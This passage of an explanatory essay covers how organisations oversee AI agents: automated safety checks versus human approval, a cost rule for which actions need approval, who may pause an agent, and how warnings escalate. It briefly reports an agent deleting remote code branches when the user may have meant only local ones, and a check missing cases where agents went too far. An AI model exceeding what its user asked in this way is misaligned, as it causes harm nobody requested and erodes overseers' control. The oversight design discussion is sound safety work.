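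Some agents, or the software that checks them, will also be more accurate than the people reviewing them. Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than the company's testers did. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose which of the two to use, so the groups may have been doing different tasks.

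People still have an advantage over AI agents in knowing what their own instructions meant. Anthropic keeps a log of mistakes made by its own staff's agents. In one case, a user asked an agent to clean up "old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent deleted branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local copies.

An early version of the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The user could have quickly corrected that mistake. Allegheny County's call screeners also had information the software lacked, because they had heard the caller. It makes sense to save people's attention for questions they can answer better than software, and to let software look for commands that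 are dangerous whatever the user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Which actions should wait

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of expert opinion and not a government rule, offers guidance on overseeing AI agents. It says that because people can't approve every action in a long task, organizations should decide where a person steps in based on how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. They can review some actions in batches and relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. When one agent passes work to others, whoever runs the system that coordinates them should keep oversight of the whole chain.

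A rough calculation can turn this into a rule. Let r be the chance that an action is wrong, c the chance that the reviewer catches it if it is, U the harm that nobody could undo afterward, and k the cost of the review and the delay. Leaving aside good actions that the reviewer refuses by mistake, approval is worthwhile when

rcU > k.

Suppose each review of an order to scrap the $300 chair costs $1, and the agent is wrong about the damage 2% of the time. If the reviewer catches half of those errors, requiring her approval saves $3 on average, which is more than the review costs. If she catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it saves about 82 cents, so the review isn't worth having.

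The $300 refund is different because a clerk who checks the day's payments before 6 p.m. can recall most of the wrong ones, and the remaining harm might average $20. Assuming the same error and catch rates, approval would then save at most 20 cents for each dollar it cost. The shop should let the refund go into the day's batch and instead require approval before the agent has the chair scrapped. Adding a checkpoint to every step would make things worse, because a tired reviewer catches fewer errors at all of them.

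By the same reasoning, approval makes most sense for:

- actions that nobody can undo, such as destroying goods or publishing private information
- unusually large payments, including several small ones that add up
- the plan for a long or unfamiliar task, before the agent starts

The shop can stop requiring an approval once it has evidence that the agent is reliable. If careful checks of 300 decisions find no errors, the shop can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The checks must be careful because, if reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, an agent that gets 3% of decisions wrong still has about a 30% chance of showing no errors in 300 decisions. The count should restart with each new version of the agent.

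### Who may stop an agent, and what happens to her

Anyone watching the refund agent should be able to pause it without asking permission. Suppose a 20-minute pause delays 60 refunds and annoys each customer by the equivalent of $1, while a faulty agent left running for those 20 minutes would lose 60 payments of $80. Pausing would then save $4,800 if the agent is faulty and cost $60 if it is working properly. By the break-even rule for overrides, the person watching should pause the agent if they think the chance that something is badly wrong is more than about 1.2%. If the finance clerk could recover half of the money, the threshold would rise to only about 2.4%.

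Restarting the agent is a different decision from stopping it, because by then there is time to think. The shop could require a second person to look at the log before the agent resumes, so that the colleague who set it up can't switch it back on alone. That second person should be on duty whenever the agent is running, or workers will hesitate to press a button that stops everything until Monday.

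The low threshold applies only if pausing causes little disruption. Halting an agent between sending a payment and recording it could lead a colleague to pay the customer again, so the software should finish or clearly mark the step in progress. Someone also has to be able to help waiting customers without the agent. If the agent manages something that can't safely stop, such as the supply of medicines to a ward, staff need a tested way to take over before they halt it. The European rules that will require a safe way to stop high-risk systems leave much of this to employers.

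How the shop responds to a pause will affect whether anyone uses the button again. The shop should judge the worker on what she could see at the time and lower her output target to account for the lost 20 minutes. It should then replay the task and tell her what it found, so that she learns which signs matter. If only one of her ten pauses catches a real fault, a manager who looks only at how often she was right would tell her to stop, even though the nine mistaken pauses cost the shop $540 and the other saved it $4,800.

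She also needs another way to raise her warning if her manager ignores it and restarts the agent. Colleen Taylor took her warnings about Robodebt to the head of her department, and the averaging continued. According to 日本時事新聞, any OpenAI employee can propose that the company disclose an incident publicly, and its safety advisory group decides when people disagree. The group is part of the company, so it is not an independent check, but under this process the manager who wanted the agent running is not the only person who decides what happens to the warning.
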